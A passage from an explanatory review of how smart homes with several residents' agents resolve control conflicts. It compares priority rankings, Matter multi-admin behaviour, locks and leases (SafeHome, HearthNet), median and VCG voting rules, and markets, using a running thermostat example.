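In *Competitive Agents for Intelligent Home Automation*, Michalski, Pohling and Holthaus (2017) propose ranking a smart home's functions instead of its users. Each of their agents has one simple goal, such as keeping the lights off in empty rooms. In a first survey, 52 people named functions they would like a smart home to perform. Their answers and the researchers' own ideas produced 30 goals, of which 19 were feasible in the team's research apartment.

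In a second survey, which received 126 responses, participants compared these goals in pairs. They decided whether the two might conflict, which was more important and how they would handle the situation themselves. They also assigned each goal to a category. From the answers, Michalski and colleagues derived the order

safety > security > energy saving > comfort,

in which any agent in a higher category beats any agent in a lower one. A finer ranking settles conflicts within each category. For example, when everyone leaves home, one agent wants to keep all the lights off to save energy, and another wants to switch some on at random to deter burglars. Security outranks energy saving, so the second agent gets control of the lights.

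This order has more empirical support than one an installer chose, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether Tom is more important than Ruth. But the paper doesn't report how large the majorities were, and respondents were weighing goals for a home in general. Someone who would put saving energy above comfort in their own home might feel differently if they were cold and a flatmate saved the money. Under this order, Amir's agent, which tries to keep the bill low, would override Tom's agent every time they disagreed about the flat's heating.

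Michalski and colleagues also give people priority over all agents, so that residents never lose control of their home. This is sensible when the agents are functions of the house, but personal agents complicate it. If Tom tells his agent to set 22 degrees and the command counts as his own, it overrides Ruth's agent, even if Ruth gave hers an equally clear instruction before going to sleep. If it counts as an agent's command, Tom can still override Ruth's agent by getting up and turning the dial.

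### Ranks that change with the situation

Critics of fixed priorities object that the right order depends on the circumstances. Chaki and Bouguettaya (2021), in *Adaptive Priority-based Conflict Resolution of IoT Services*, describe two residents who disagree about the air conditioning. One is 30, has a cold and wants 25 degrees. The other is 50, is well and wants 19. A rule that favours the older resident would set the room to 19 degrees even though the younger one is sick. If they disagreed about the television's volume instead, it might make sense to favour whichever resident had a hearing impairment.

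Their method recalculates priorities for each conflict from the residents' age, illness, and visual and hearing impairments. First, someone compares these factors in pairs on a scale from 1 to 9. For air conditioning, the researchers judge illness to be 7 times as important as age and 5 times as important as either impairment. The method takes the geometric mean of each factor's comparisons and scales the results so that they add up to 1. This gives illness a weight of 0.63, each impairment 0.15 and age 0.06. (The paper prints 0.617 for age, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.)

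Combined with the residents' profiles, the weights give the sick resident a priority of 0.72 and the other 0.28. The temperature is then

0.72 × 25 + 0.28 × 19 ≈ 23.3 degrees.

The higher-ranked resident therefore doesn't win outright, as in BACnet, but pulls the result further in their direction.

The example is persuasive, but the evaluation doesn't show that residents would accept such decisions. Chaki and Bouguettaya merged sensor data from four individual residents to imitate a shared home and assigned ages, illnesses and impairments at random. They also generated the "correct" answers by simulation. A consistency check can show whether the pairwise comparisons contradict each other, but not whether 7 is the right score for illness.

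Adaptive ranks also lose some advantages of a fixed order. Ruth can remember that safety comes before comfort, but she can't easily work out in advance how much her flatmate's cold will raise the temperature. The arbiter also needs medical information, and an agent can gain by exaggerating its principal's symptoms. A household could avoid much of this with a few fixed orders for situations that everyone can recognise. For example, Ruth's agent could have priority over the bedroom temperature while she sleeps after a night shift, and Tom's over the living room during working hours. The flatmates would still need to agree on these exceptions, but an agent could apply them without weights.

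### Challenging the installer's order

The other serious objection is that a ranking entrenches whoever installed the system. The installer can put their own agent at the top, and the others have few occasions to question the ranking because it applies automatically. Kratos's limits on adding users have the same effect, since nobody can rank a newcomer above themselves. That protects an owner from a malicious guest, but it also means three tenants can never outvote a landlord at level 0.

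Ranking by function can limit this advantage. The landlord's agent would have high priority when it prevents a pipe from freezing and none when the landlord merely prefers a cooler flat. Somebody then has to classify each command, because the landlord's agent has a reason to describe every reduction in temperature as damp control. A narrow definition helps because residents can check a limit such as "keep every room above 8 degrees", whereas "protect the building" could cover almost anything.

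Residents also need a way to contest a decision. Kratos+ tells them when they have lost, and it can ask a higher-ranking resident to accept a common range. Both features make the ranking less rigid, but the higher-ranking resident can refuse the request. In a rented flat, residents could contest decisions effectively only if everyone could see the ranking and someone other than the landlord heard complaints about it. The log of commands would be useful evidence if it identified the principal behind each one.

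Expiry dates are easier to introduce. Kratos+ automatically removes temporary users when their access expires, so a guest with two days' access can't unlock the door on the third. Individual commands could expire too. If Tom's 23 degrees lapsed at midnight unless he renewed it, the energy program would regain control even if he had left for the week. The household could also put an expiry date on the landlord's ranking, so that it lasted until the next lease renewal and then needed everyone's agreement again.

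## The case for exclusive, time-limited control

Some conflicts occur only because two commands arrive at the same time. Supporters of exclusive control want to lock devices the way databases lock records, making one program wait until another has finished. An agent gets sole control of a thermostat, for example, for a limited time and releases it when it is done. The arbiter has to track whose turn it is, but it doesn't have to decide which agent's user is more important.

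### The last command wins

Smart home devices usually follow a simpler rule: they carry out every command as it arrives, so the latest one stays in force. When household members use different apps or assistants, "the last command given applies in each case," according to *What is the Matter Multi-admin feature?*, a help page from the manufacturer Meross.

Matter is a standard that lets devices from different manufacturers work with Apple Home, Google Home, Alexa and other platforms. Each platform's network of devices is a "fabric" with its own administrator. According to Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter multiple fabrics feature*, one device can operate in several fabrics at once, under unconnected administrators. matter-smarthome's *Matter 1.6* explains that certified devices must support at least five fabrics, though Apple Home takes up two of them. Tom could therefore control the flat's thermostat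 from Apple Home, Ruth from Google Home and the landlord from a third platform. Matter 1.6, released in June 2026, also lets several controllers run a single shared fabric, temporarily or permanently. CableLabs (2026) mentions roommates and visiting technicians as possible users.

Matter offers much less help when these controllers disagree. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.0 Core Specification* (2022) lists four kinds of interaction with a device: reading a value, subscribing to its changes, writing a value and invoking a command. None of them reserves the device. Under the thermostat rules from version 1.5.1, as reproduced in the software library Matter.js, any controller can write a new setpoint within the permitted limits, and doing so cancels the active preset. A controller can also place a "hold" with an expiry time on the setpoint, but the rules describe this as protection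 against the thermostat's own schedule and don't mention other controllers.

Matter protects longer edits by holding changes to the list of presets or the weekly schedule until the controller commits them. In sample code on BoxMatrix, a controller has 3 seconds to finish editing presets and 9 seconds for schedules. Changes to the setpoint, which agents are more likely to send conflicting commands about, take effect at once.

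Suppose Ruth's agent checks the thermostat every ten minutes, starting at 9:00, and sets it to 19 degrees if it finds another value. Tom's agent checks every two minutes, starting at 9:01, and sets it to 21. The thermostat is set to 19 from 9:00 to 9:01, from 9:10 to 9:11, and so on, for a total of six minutes each hour. It is set to 21 for the other 54 because Tom's agent checks more often. If both agents subscribe to changes instead, each immediately reverses the other's setting, and the thermostat switches back and forth as fast as the network allows.

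Matter 1.6 offers a partial remedy. *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup*, the Connectivity Standards Alliance's release announcement, acknowledges that today's thermostats may end up "executing whatever instruction arrives". A platform can now instead send a suggestion that names one of the thermostat's presets and expires after a set time. The thermostat compares the suggestion with the user's preferences and current conditions. If someone has just adjusted the thermostat by hand, for example, it can keep that setting and send the platform a standard explanation. *Matter 1.6 Spec* (Sikdar, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a utility suggests an energy-saving setting, a home routine requests more cooling, and the owner has just turned the dial.

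This makes the thermostat the arbiter. But the specification doesn't define how the thermostat should decide, as matter-smarthome points out, so each manufacturer will write its own rule. An agent that sends an ordinary command instead of a suggestion would presumably avoid the evaluation.

### Locks and serial order

*Home, SafeHome* (Ahsan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) applies database methods to routines, which are sequences of commands. In one example, a routine opens the garage at eleven on Monday night, sends a robotic bin out to the driveway and closes the garage again. If a resident goes to bed at the same time and starts another routine that turns off the outside lights, locks the doors and closes the garage, the door may come down on the bin. Both routines would have worked if one had finished before the other started.

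SafeHome, the team's system, runs on a hub in the home and gives each device a virtual lock. Before a routine starts, it must get the locks for all the devices it will use. If any lock is unavailable, the routine releases the ones it has and tries again later, so two routines can't each hold a device that the other is waiting for.

SafeHome also makes routines atomic, which means either all the commands take effect or the system cancels the routine and undoes what it has done. A resident can mark some commands as optional, so a failed light bulb doesn't prevent the front door from locking. The system can't undo every physical effect, such as the water a sprinkler released before the system turned it off.

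The locks put the routines in a serial order, so the result is the same as if they had run one at a time. This would prevent the faulty setpoint of 18 degrees described earlier, because the grid operator's programme and Tom's agent could no longer both act on the same old reading.

Ahsan and colleagues offer households three levels of strictness, in addition to today's practice. Their example is two people who both start a breakfast routine that makes coffee for 4 minutes and then pancakes for 5. The times in this table follow from those figures.

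| Level | What can run at the same time | Two breakfasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (today's practice) | Everything | One person's routine can interrupt the other's coffee |
| Eventual | Any routines whose final result matches some serial order | 14 minutes |
| Partitioned strict | Only routines that use different devices | 18 minutes |
| Global strict | One routine in the whole home | 18 minutes |

The eventual level saves four minutes because the second coffee can brew while the first pancakes cook. Global strictness is useful when separate devices can interfere with each other, as when running a dishwasher and a dryer together would trip the power.

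Much of the speed comes from lock leases. A routine can lend its lock on a device to another routine before it starts using the device or after it has finished. The loan lasts for the borrower's estimated time plus 10 percent. If the borrower needs longer, SafeHome takes the lock back and cancels the borrowing routine. Under one of SafeHome's scheduling methods, a routine that has waited too long goes to the front of the queue.

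The team tested these levels in emulated scenarios based partly on records from three family homes. In the busiest home scenario, four people started 29 routines on 31 devices within 25 minutes. The median routine finished 16 times faster at the eventual level than at the global strict level, and about as quickly as under today's practice. In a simulated factory with 50 workers, the eventual level was 23 percent slower than today's practice. The eventual level always produced a final state that matched running the routines one at a time in some order, while today's practice sometimes didn't. Switching off lock leases made routines take 3 to 5.5 times as long.

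In exchange for this speed, residents may see odd intermediate states, such as a light that another routine changes before the first has finished. Most people would accept that for lights. With a door lock, an intermediate state could leave the door open, which may be what the household wanted to avoid. That is a reason to choose a stricter level for some devices.

SafeHome solves the garage problem but not the thermostat dispute. If Tom's routine sets 21 degrees and Ruth's sets 19, both succeed in a fraction of a second, and the later one in the serial order overwrites the earlier one. Ahsan and colleagues compare this to "last writer wins" in databases. Ruth's agent could avoid being overwritten by requesting 19 degrees as a single eight-hour command, since SafeHome protects long commands from interruption, but Tom's agent would then have to wait until it finished.

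### Leases that go out of date

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HearthNet*, use leases to control language-model agents. Their prototype has four agents on separate machines. A root agent receives the user's requests, one manager controls devices through Home Assistant, and another operates apps on an Android phone. The fourth, a "librarian", records events in a Git repository, a store that keeps every past version of its contents and gives each an identifier. A request passes through four stages:

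1. **Ground.** The agent loads the current state of the devices, the policy and the latest version identifier from the repository, so it doesn't rely on its memory of an earlier conversation.
2. **Propose.** The root agent divides the request into tasks. The managers translate these into device commands but don't send them yet.
3. **Verify and grant.** The root agent checks that each command is based on the latest version, fits what the user currently wants and complies with the policy. If so, it issues a lease.
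4. **Execute and record.** The manager sends the command with its lease to an adapter, a simple program that operates the device. The librarian records the proposal, the decision and the result.

The lease has seven parts. If the flat used HearthNet, a lease for Ruth's agent might contain the following.

| Part of the lease | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent that may use it | Ruth's agent |
| Device | Thermostat |
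| Permitted operation and range | Change the setpoint to between 18 and 20 degrees |
| Version of the home's state | 412 |
| Version of the policy | 9 |
| Expiry | 09:01 |
| Reason, in words a person can read | Ruth is asleep after a night shift |

The adapter rejects a command if its lease is missing, has expired, doesn't cover the operation or refers to an old version of the home's state. In the team's demonstration, a manager restarts after a crash and tries to repeat an earlier command. The root agent compares the version in the command with the latest one, finds that the home has changed and rejects the command. The manager must then load the current state and ask for a new lease.

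SafeHome makes a routine wait before it starts, whereas HearthNet lets agents prepare commands in parallel and rejects any that are out of date. Either method would prevent the faulty setpoint of 18. HearthNet would reject the command from the grid operator's programme because it was based on the version before Tom's agent changed the temperature, and the programme would have to read the setpoint again.

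In live runs, HearthNet detected and resolved all 5 conflicts and rejected all 5 stale commands and all 5 expired or invalid leases, with no false rejections. In a separate scene, the user said only "I'm working from home today", and the agents successfully adjusted the lights, speaker and television in 4 of 5 runs, with a median delay of 8 seconds. The other run failed because the phone agent mistook one app icon for another. Checking a lease took less than 0.01 milliseconds in at least 95 percent of cases, so almost all the delay came from the language models.

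These results are encouraging for a demonstration, but five runs can't establish reliability. A system that failed 45 percent of the time would still succeed five times in a row about once in twenty attempts. Zhan and colleagues tested four agents and about ten devices in one installation, and they assume that agents may crash but are honest. All the agents worked for the same user. In the flat, the vendor's service might give a false reason for its lease, and the test didn't cover that case.

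The lease doesn't determine who wins, either. In the conflict scene, an evening schedule tries to dim the lights while the work-from-home settings are still active. The root agent consults the history and keeps the current lighting because an explicit request should outrank a schedule. Here a language model applies a priority rule, and the lease only enforces the outcome. It is also debatable whether the request was explicit, since the user had mentioned working from home and the agents had chosen the brightness.

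### When the order of replies decides

If an arbiter grants requests in order of arrival, small differences in speed can determine who gets the device. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, using a simulated grid where agents move between squares and no two can occupy the same one. For each of eight situations with six agents, the researchers kept every agent's intended move the same and tried all 720 orders of arrival. When the program carried out moves one at a time, a situation in which agents competed for squares had four different outcomes, depending only on the order.

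Alternatively, the program can collect all the moves first and settle them together. It can then reject every competing move, or choose a winner by fixed rank, random ticket or rotation. When the ranks or tickets were held constant, the order of arrival no longer affected where the agents ended up. Scripted agents were then given 24 time steps to reach their goals.

| Rule | Depends on order of arrival? | Agents through a doorway (of six) | Agents blocked eight or more times in a row |
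|---|---|---|---|
| Reject all competing moves | No | 31% | 69% |
| One at a time, as they arrive | Yes | 90% | 4% |
| Together, fixed rank | No | 92% | 8% |
| Together, random tickets | No | 90% | 7% |
| Together, rotating rank | No | 89% | 8% |

Rejecting every competing request is impartial, but little gets done. In another task, four agents had to visit the same square and return home. None succeeded under this rule, while all four succeeded under each of the others. Batching requests and drawing tickets got about as many agents through the doorway as serving them in order of arrival, and it keeps agents from gaining by being quick.

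Chen and colleagues also found a fault that could affect the flat's battery. Four users requested a resource that could serve between one and four of them. An older version of the program checked each request separately against the same initial state and overbooked the resource in all 72 cases where demand exceeded capacity. The vendor's service and Amir's agent could each find enough charge for its own plan, but together commit more than the battery holds. Checking the requests jointly or queuing them prevents this.

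The grid is very different from a home, and scripts made the moves in these tests. In the 30 language-model runs the team examined, no two agents made valid requests for the same square. The study therefore shows how the rules work, but not how language models would behave under them. The researchers also don't claim that random tickets are fair over the long run.

### Stopping what another agent began

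A strict lock can be unreasonable when someone is standing next to the device. If Tom sets an alarm with one voice assistant and leaves the room, Ruth shouldn't have to work out which assistant he used before she can silence it. Amazon's *Human Interface Design*, guidance for products with several voice agents, recommends that any compatible agent be able to stop a sounding timer, alarm or reminder, whichever agent created it. Amazon calls such commands "Universal Device Commands", a category that also includes controls for the whole device, such as volume.

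The guidance limits what the second agent learns. The agent should learn only that a timer it can stop is sounding, not who set the timer or for how long. It may use this information only to carry out the request, and a command to one agent must not bypass another's security checks. In HearthNet, by contrast, agents consult a detailed shared history. That suits a single user, but in the flat it could show the landlord's agent when Ruth sleeps.

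Amazon also combines exclusive turns with interruption. Its *Baseline Guidance Summary* says that while one agent is sending a customer's speech to the cloud, no others should respond to their wake words. Once that agent is speaking, the customer should be able to interrupt it by calling another.

This works well for alarms because silence is nearly always safe. Stopping a heater on a freezing night is less clearly safe, and unlocking a door doesn't count as stopping the lock. A household could extend the principle to devices with a harmless resting state, such as speakers and lights, and let only certain people end a lease on the others.

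### Who gets the next turn

Locks and leases prevent collisions, but they don't determine which agent should get the device next. If the arbiter gives each new lease to the first agent that asks, the fastest one can win every time. In HearthNet, each language-model step typically took 1 to 5 seconds. The grid operator's much simpler program could respond in milliseconds, so each time a lease on the thermostat expired, it could request another before Ruth's agent had finished reading the notice.

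Batching removes this advantage if the arbiter waits long enough for the slowest agent. A one-minute window would hardly matter for heating but would be tiresome for someone waiting at a locked door. Random tickets can be abused in a different way, because Tom could register three agents and triple his chances. The arbiter should therefore issue one ticket per principal, so it must know whom each agent works for.

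Quotas prevent one person from holding the device indefinitely, but equal quotas can be unfair when residents' needs differ. Suppose each resident gets ten hours of exclusive control over the thermostat a week. Ruth works three night shifts and needs eight hours of sleep after each, so her quota covers only one full sleep. The household could give her more hours, but it would then have to decide whose need is greater, which turn-taking was supposed to avoid.

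Expiry limits the damage from crashed agents and forgotten commands, but the right duration depends on the job. A lease that ends after five minutes makes the agents compete for control twelve times an hour, and one that lasts all day can leave Tom cold until evening. The device also needs a setting to return to when nobody holds a lease, like the default in BACnet's priority array.

Exclusive control also depends on every command going through the system that enforces the locks. SafeHome's locks exist only on its hub, so an agent that reaches the thermostat through the manufacturer's cloud could ignore them. A lock on one device also doesn't stop another device from counteracting it. The grid operator's programme can hold the thermostat while Tom's agent holds the electric heater's smart plug, so the heater can still cancel the saving. Global strictness would keep the two routines from running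 at the same time, but the heater could still come on as soon as the programme's routine ends.

Turn-taking works best for jobs that finish, such as running a wash cycle or charging a car before morning. Temperature is harder because the residents need it at the same time. If Tom's and Ruth's agents controlled the thermostat in alternate hours, the setting would switch between 21 and 19 degrees all day, and Ruth would still be too warm for half of her sleep.

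## The case for calculating a compromise

The thermostat could hold 20 degrees all day, one degree from what Tom and Ruth each want, instead of alternating between 21 and 19. Supporters of this approach want the arbiter to combine all the principals' preferences instead of choosing a winner. Kratos+ already does this in part when it looks for a range that two residents share, and so does Chaki and Bouguettaya's weighted average. But the calculation relies on numbers from the agents, and an agent may get its principal a better result by supplying false ones.

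### The mean and the median

Suppose all three residents are at home and awake. Amir's agent requests 18 degrees, Ruth's 21 and Tom's 24. The mean and the median (the middle value when the requests are in order) are both 21.

Tom's agent now reports 33 instead of 24. The mean rises to (18 + 21 + 33) / 3 = 24, exactly what Tom wants, while the median stays at 21. If the agent knows the other requests, it doesn't even have to guess how much to exaggerate. To make the mean of n reports equal t, it should report

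n × t − (the sum of the other reports),

which in this case is 3 × 24 − 39 = 33.

Amir's agent can use the same formula and reply with 0, which brings the mean down to 18. If the thermostat accepts only requests from 5 to 30 degrees, the contest ends with Amir's agent reporting 5, Ruth's 28 and Tom's 30. The mean is 21 again, but none of the reports is true. With limits of 10 and 25, the contest would end at 20. The temperature would then depend on the permitted range, which nobody chose with this in mind.

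### Why exaggeration doesn't move the median

The median is strategyproof, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting, as long as everyone's preferences are single-peaked. A person with single-peaked preferences has one favourite temperature and likes the room less the further it moves from that temperature in either direction, though they may dislike one direction more than the other.

Tom's favourite is 24 and the median is 21. If his agent reports any other number above 21, the median doesn't change. If it reports 19, the median falls to 19, which is worse for him. Amir's favourite is below 21, so his agent can't gain by misreporting either, and Ruth already has her favourite. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey, adds that groups can't gain by coordinating their reports.

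Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, proved that there are few alternatives. He considered procedures in which each person reports only a favourite, and required them to be strategyproof, to treat everyone alike and never to choose an outcome when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Every such procedure is a median of the reports and some fixed ballots, of which there must be fewer than there are people. For n people with reports p and fixed ballots a, the result is

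median(p₁, …, pₙ, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

Fixed ballots are useful when only two people disagree, because two requests have no middle value. If Tom's agent asks for 21 degrees and Ruth's asks for 19, a fixed ballot of 20 makes the result 20, and Tom's agent can't change that by asking for 30. A fixed ballot of 18 would make the result 19. With three residents, two fixed ballots of 19 would keep the flat at 19 unless all three wanted it warmer or all three wanted it cooler.

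Someone therefore has to choose the fixed ballots and decide who votes. If the landlord's agent and the grid operator's programme each get a ballot and both ask for 17, the median of the five reports is 18 instead of 21. As with random tickets, each principal should have only one ballot, however many agents they register.

### Linked settings and choices without an order

Real preferences may not be single-peaked, as *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) points out. Suppose Tom wants the heating at 22 degrees. If he can't have that, he would rather have it at 16 and use his electric heater than pay for 19. The other agents ask for 16 and 19. If Tom's agent honestly reports 22, the median is 19, his least favourite of the three. If it reports 16, the median is 16, which he prefers.

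Devices with several settings cause more trouble. The obvious method, taking the median of each setting separately, can produce a result that nobody asked for. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) gives an example in which three people want (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the result is (0, 0, 0). In the flat, this could happen if each resident wanted to heat only their own bedroom. Each room would get two votes against heating and one in favour, so all three would stay cold.

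Separate medians are at least strategyproof if nobody's wish for one setting depends on another, but wishes for heating and ventilation do depend on each other. Tom may want 21 degrees with the ventilation on low but only 18 with it on high, because he doesn't want to pay for heat that goes straight outside. If he expects the others to vote for high ventilation, his agent should ask for 18, even though his ideal combination includes 21.

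No clever formula avoids this. Border and Jordan, in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, found that such links between settings lead to dictatorship, in which one person's report alone determines the outcome. Zhou (1991), in *Impossibility of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Economies with Pure Public Goods*, proved a similar result for any decision with more than one dimension, if people may hold any continuous and convex preferences. (Convex preferences roughly mean that people like mixtures of two options at least as much as the worse of the two.)

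Some options can't be put in order. If the residents disagree about which of three playlists to put on in the living room, no playlist is between the other two. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that procedures for such choices are almost always open to manipulation. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) applies this theorem to a robot that acts for several people and learns what they want from their demonstrations. If people care little about the demonstration itself, a deterministic procedure gives nobody a reason to mislead the robot only if one person decides or only two outcomes are possible.

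### Making people live with their own requests

In December 2020, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues published a second paper with the same main title, in which they look for a way around Gibbard's theorem. They propose that people will be more honest if they have to bear the consequences of what they demonstrate.

Tom can gain by lying about which playlist he prefers. If he, Ruth and Amir vote honestly, each picks a different playlist and the system breaks the tie at random. Tom values his first choice at 0.6, his second at 0.4 and his third at 0, so an honest vote is worth (0.6 + 0.4 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.33 to him. If he votes for his second choice instead, it wins with two votes, which is worth 0.4 to him.

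Now suppose each resident votes by first listening to a playlist alone, and cares as much about that as about the music in the living room. Tom then gets 0.6 + 0.33 = 0.93 from voting honestly and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 from lying. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that, with three voters and three options, this change reduces the share of possible preferences open to manipulation from a third to a ninth.

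They also prove that the problem disappears if the demonstration matters enough to people. If people score outcomes in whole numbers up to M, and care more than M times as much about their own demonstration as about the robot's action, then no procedure gives them a reason to mislead, because they would lose more by lying than they could gain from the shared decision.

An arbiter could use this by learning from the temperatures the residents choose in their own bedrooms. Tom could set his to 33 degrees to influence the living room, but he would have to sleep in that heat. Still, the condition is hard to meet. One uncomfortable night might be worth it to Tom if it makes the living room warmer all winter, and an agent that only sends the arbiter a number gives up nothing by lying. The household also couldn't rely on good lies being hard to work out, because Fickinger and colleagues show that,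 for a common learning method, a program can quickly calculate the best misleading demonstration.

### Adding up discomfort

Another weakness of the median is that it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If Amir and Ruth want 18 degrees and Tom wants 23, the median is 18, even if Tom is shivering and the others would barely notice an extra degree.

A weighted sum of utilities takes this into account. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for someone, and the arbiter chooses the temperature x with the highest value of

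w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

where uᵢ is person i's utility and wᵢ the weight the household gives it. Janz and colleagues consider this method suitable for conflicts of degree, such as comfort against cost.

The result depends on how the arbiter measures discomfort. This table shows three possibilities for requests of 18, 18 and 23, with equal weights.

| What the arbiter minimises | Temperature |
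|---|---|
| Total number of degrees from what people want | 18 (the median) |
| Total of the squared distances | 19.7 (the mean) |
| Distance for the person furthest from their wish | 20.5 (midway between the extremes) |

Squaring makes large deviations count for more, so Tom's five-degree deviation pulls the temperature up. The third rule protects whoever is worst off. But the second and third rules both reward exaggeration. Under the third, Tom's agent could get him 23 degrees by asking for 28.

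Comparing one person's discomfort with another's is harder. Suppose Ruth's agent assigns her 3 points of discomfort for each degree above 19, and Tom's assigns him 1 point for each degree below 21. Ruth may suffer three times as much per degree, or the two agents may use the scale differently. The residents' choices can show that Ruth minds 22 degrees more than 20, but not how much discomfort a point represents. If her agent multiplied all her scores by ten, they would predict the same choices, but the sum would favour her almost every time.

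The arbiter could give everyone the same total utility to distribute. Fickinger and colleagues do this in the first of their two papers, where each person's utilities add up to 1. This stops an agent from gaining influence by multiplying its scores, but it also assumes that everyone has equally much at stake. Someone who slightly prefers one temperature then has as much influence as someone who can't sleep at any other. Janz and colleagues also warn that a rule for combining utilities includes operational choices without stating them. In the flat, weighing Amir's concern for money against Ruth's for sleep means deciding who matters more, much like ranking them.

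### Charging for influence

Money provides a common scale. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) scheme, which combines ideas from three economists, each agent reports what every outcome is worth to its principal. The arbiter chooses the outcome with the highest total, and each person then pays for the loss their presence causes the others. Person i's payment is

(the highest total the others could have had without i) − (the others' total under the chosen outcome).

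Suppose the residents value three temperatures for one evening as follows.

| | 18 degrees | 21 degrees | 24 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | €4 | €2 | €0 |
| Ruth | €1 | €3 | €0 |
| Tom | €0 | €3 | €7 |
| Total | €5 | €8 | €7 |

The arbiter chooses 21 degrees. Without Amir, it would have chosen 24, giving Ruth and Tom €7 in total instead of €6, so Amir pays €1. Without Ruth, it would also have chosen 24, giving Amir and Tom €7 instead of €5, so she pays €2. Tom pays nothing, because Amir and Ruth could not have done better without him.

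If Tom's agent claims that 24 degrees is worth €9 to him, the temperature is set to 24. The others then get nothing, when they could have had €5 without him, so he pays €5. He ends up with €7 − €5 = €2, but would have had €3 if his agent had reported honestly. Because his payment depends only on the outcome and the others' reports, he can't gain by misstating his own values.

Now suppose Tom earns much more than his flatmates. The cold bothers him no more than before, but he would pay twice as much to avoid it, so his values are €0, €6 and €14. The total for 24 degrees rises to €14, compared with €11 for 21 degrees. The flat is heated to 24 degrees, Tom pays €5, and Ruth and Amir have to put up with the heat. The scheme has worked as designed, because it treats willingness to pay as a measure of need. Fickinger and colleagues raise the same concern about systems in which voters pay to express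 strong preferences, noting that willingness to pay is a poor guide to utility when wealth is unequal.

The household could use points instead of euros and give everyone the same number each week. But the proof assumes that whatever people spend is worth something to them elsewhere. If points expire on Sunday, Tom's agent has no reason to be careful with them on Saturday.

VCG payments also don't prevent collusion. If Amir's agent raises its bid for 21 degrees to €12 and Ruth's raises hers to €13, 21 degrees wins even though Tom is richer. Neither Amir nor Ruth pays anything, because 21 degrees would have won with only one of their bids.

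The fees also have to go somewhere. If the landlord collects them, the landlord profits from disagreements. If the residents share them, each person gets back part of what they paid, which changes the incentives.

### When a market can do the work

Markets suit the battery better than the temperature. Janz and colleagues recommend them when agents compete for a limited resource, but not when the agents disagree about goals. The battery's charge is a resource that Amir's agent and the vendor's service can divide and price.

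Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, studied when markets work among AI agents that buy computing services. This depends on how the resource limits overlap, where each limit applies to a group of services. If every two groups are either separate or nested one inside the other, prices can match the best central plan, and honest bidding is the best strategy under VCG payments. The proof also requires each agent's tasks to be independent, with no shared budget.

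A home could satisfy the condition on limits. If one circuit limits the car charger and the battery, and the main fuse limits everything, the first group lies inside the second. But if the grid operator then sets a joint limit for the battery and the heating, that group partly overlaps with the circuit's, because the two share only the battery.

In Lovén and colleagues' simulations, a single overlap of this kind caused a simple allocation method to miss the best result in 14.7 percent of rounds at high load. It never missed without an overlap. Even the worst of 2,000 rounds reached 95 percent of the best value, but the overlap let agents gain by lying at 13 of the 20 levels of competition tested. One remedy is for an intermediary to offer the agents a simplified version of the capacity without overlaps. This restored the best result within the simplified limits, but the system accepted about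 a fifth fewer tasks.

The guarantee of honesty also depends on using VCG payments. Even without overlaps, agents could manipulate a market with demand-based prices at 12 of the 20 levels, most often by overstating their values by 10 to 30 percent. The proofs cover only single rounds, so an agent might still accept a loss in one round to influence the price in a later one.

The overlaps matter less in a flat than in a large computing network. VCG payments make honesty the best strategy whenever the arbiter finds the exact best allocation, whatever form the limits take. With one battery, one charger and a few agents, a program can often find that allocation by checking every option.

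### A different rule for each output

Combining the features of a car is a simpler problem, because the features don't send false requests. In *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions*, Bocovich and Atlee (2014) propose giving each output its own rule for combining requests. They examined 24 automotive features and found only six outputs that more than one feature changed, so six rules were enough.

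| Output | Rule for requests of equal importance |
|---|---|
| Steering | Average |
| Acceleration | Minimum |
| Brake pressure | Maximum, or average if safety features request it while the car is swaying |
| Air flow | Maximum |
| Warning chime | Most urgent |
| Warning light | Each request in turn |

Most of the rules first sort requests into broad categories. For acceleration, the driver has priority over safety features, which have priority over convenience features such as cruise control. Within a category, the rule doesn't depend on which feature sent a request or how many there are, so engineers can add a feature without revising the rules.

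The study shows that engineers can express such rules, but not that the car would drive well. *Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions* (Zibaeenejad, Zhang and Atlee, 2017) tested a revised version with 15 features and three rules in a driving simulator. When cruise control aimed for 100 km/h and another feature enforced a limit of 90, the speed fluctuated as the second feature kept correcting it. The speed was smoother when that feature sent an upper limit instead of a target. The team also linked two outputs by passing the planned steering angle to the rule for speed, so that the car slowed down for a bend. Information could flow only one way, to avoid a loop.

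A household could adopt the same structure, using the median for temperature, the maximum for ventilation and the minimum for music volume at night. The arbiter could settle the ventilation first and pass the result to the rule for heating. Like the median, the minimum and maximum are strategyproof for single-peaked preferences, but they always favour the person at one extreme. Averaging works for steering because the same manufacturer can control all the features. In the flat, averaging would again give an agent a reason to report 33 degrees.

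### Relaxing requirements for a while

Another method changes the requirements instead of combining the commands. In *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023), each feature has a preferred requirement and a minimum acceptable one. When two features conflict, a program looks for the smallest relaxation, of a value or a time, that allows both to continue, and for actions that achieve it. In the flat, Tom's "21 degrees by nine" might become "20 degrees by half past nine", and Amir's limit of €4 a day might rise to €4.50.

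The researchers tested this on simulated drones running PX4, an open-source autopilot. One drone was delivering an organ for transplant. A safety feature was set to land it when the battery fell below 40 percent, but that threshold could be lowered to 20 percent. The delivery feature allowed no delay. The other drone had to stay inside a boundary and away from a pursuing drone. For each drone, the team ran 25 random scenarios four times, twice with relaxation and twice with a fixed priority.

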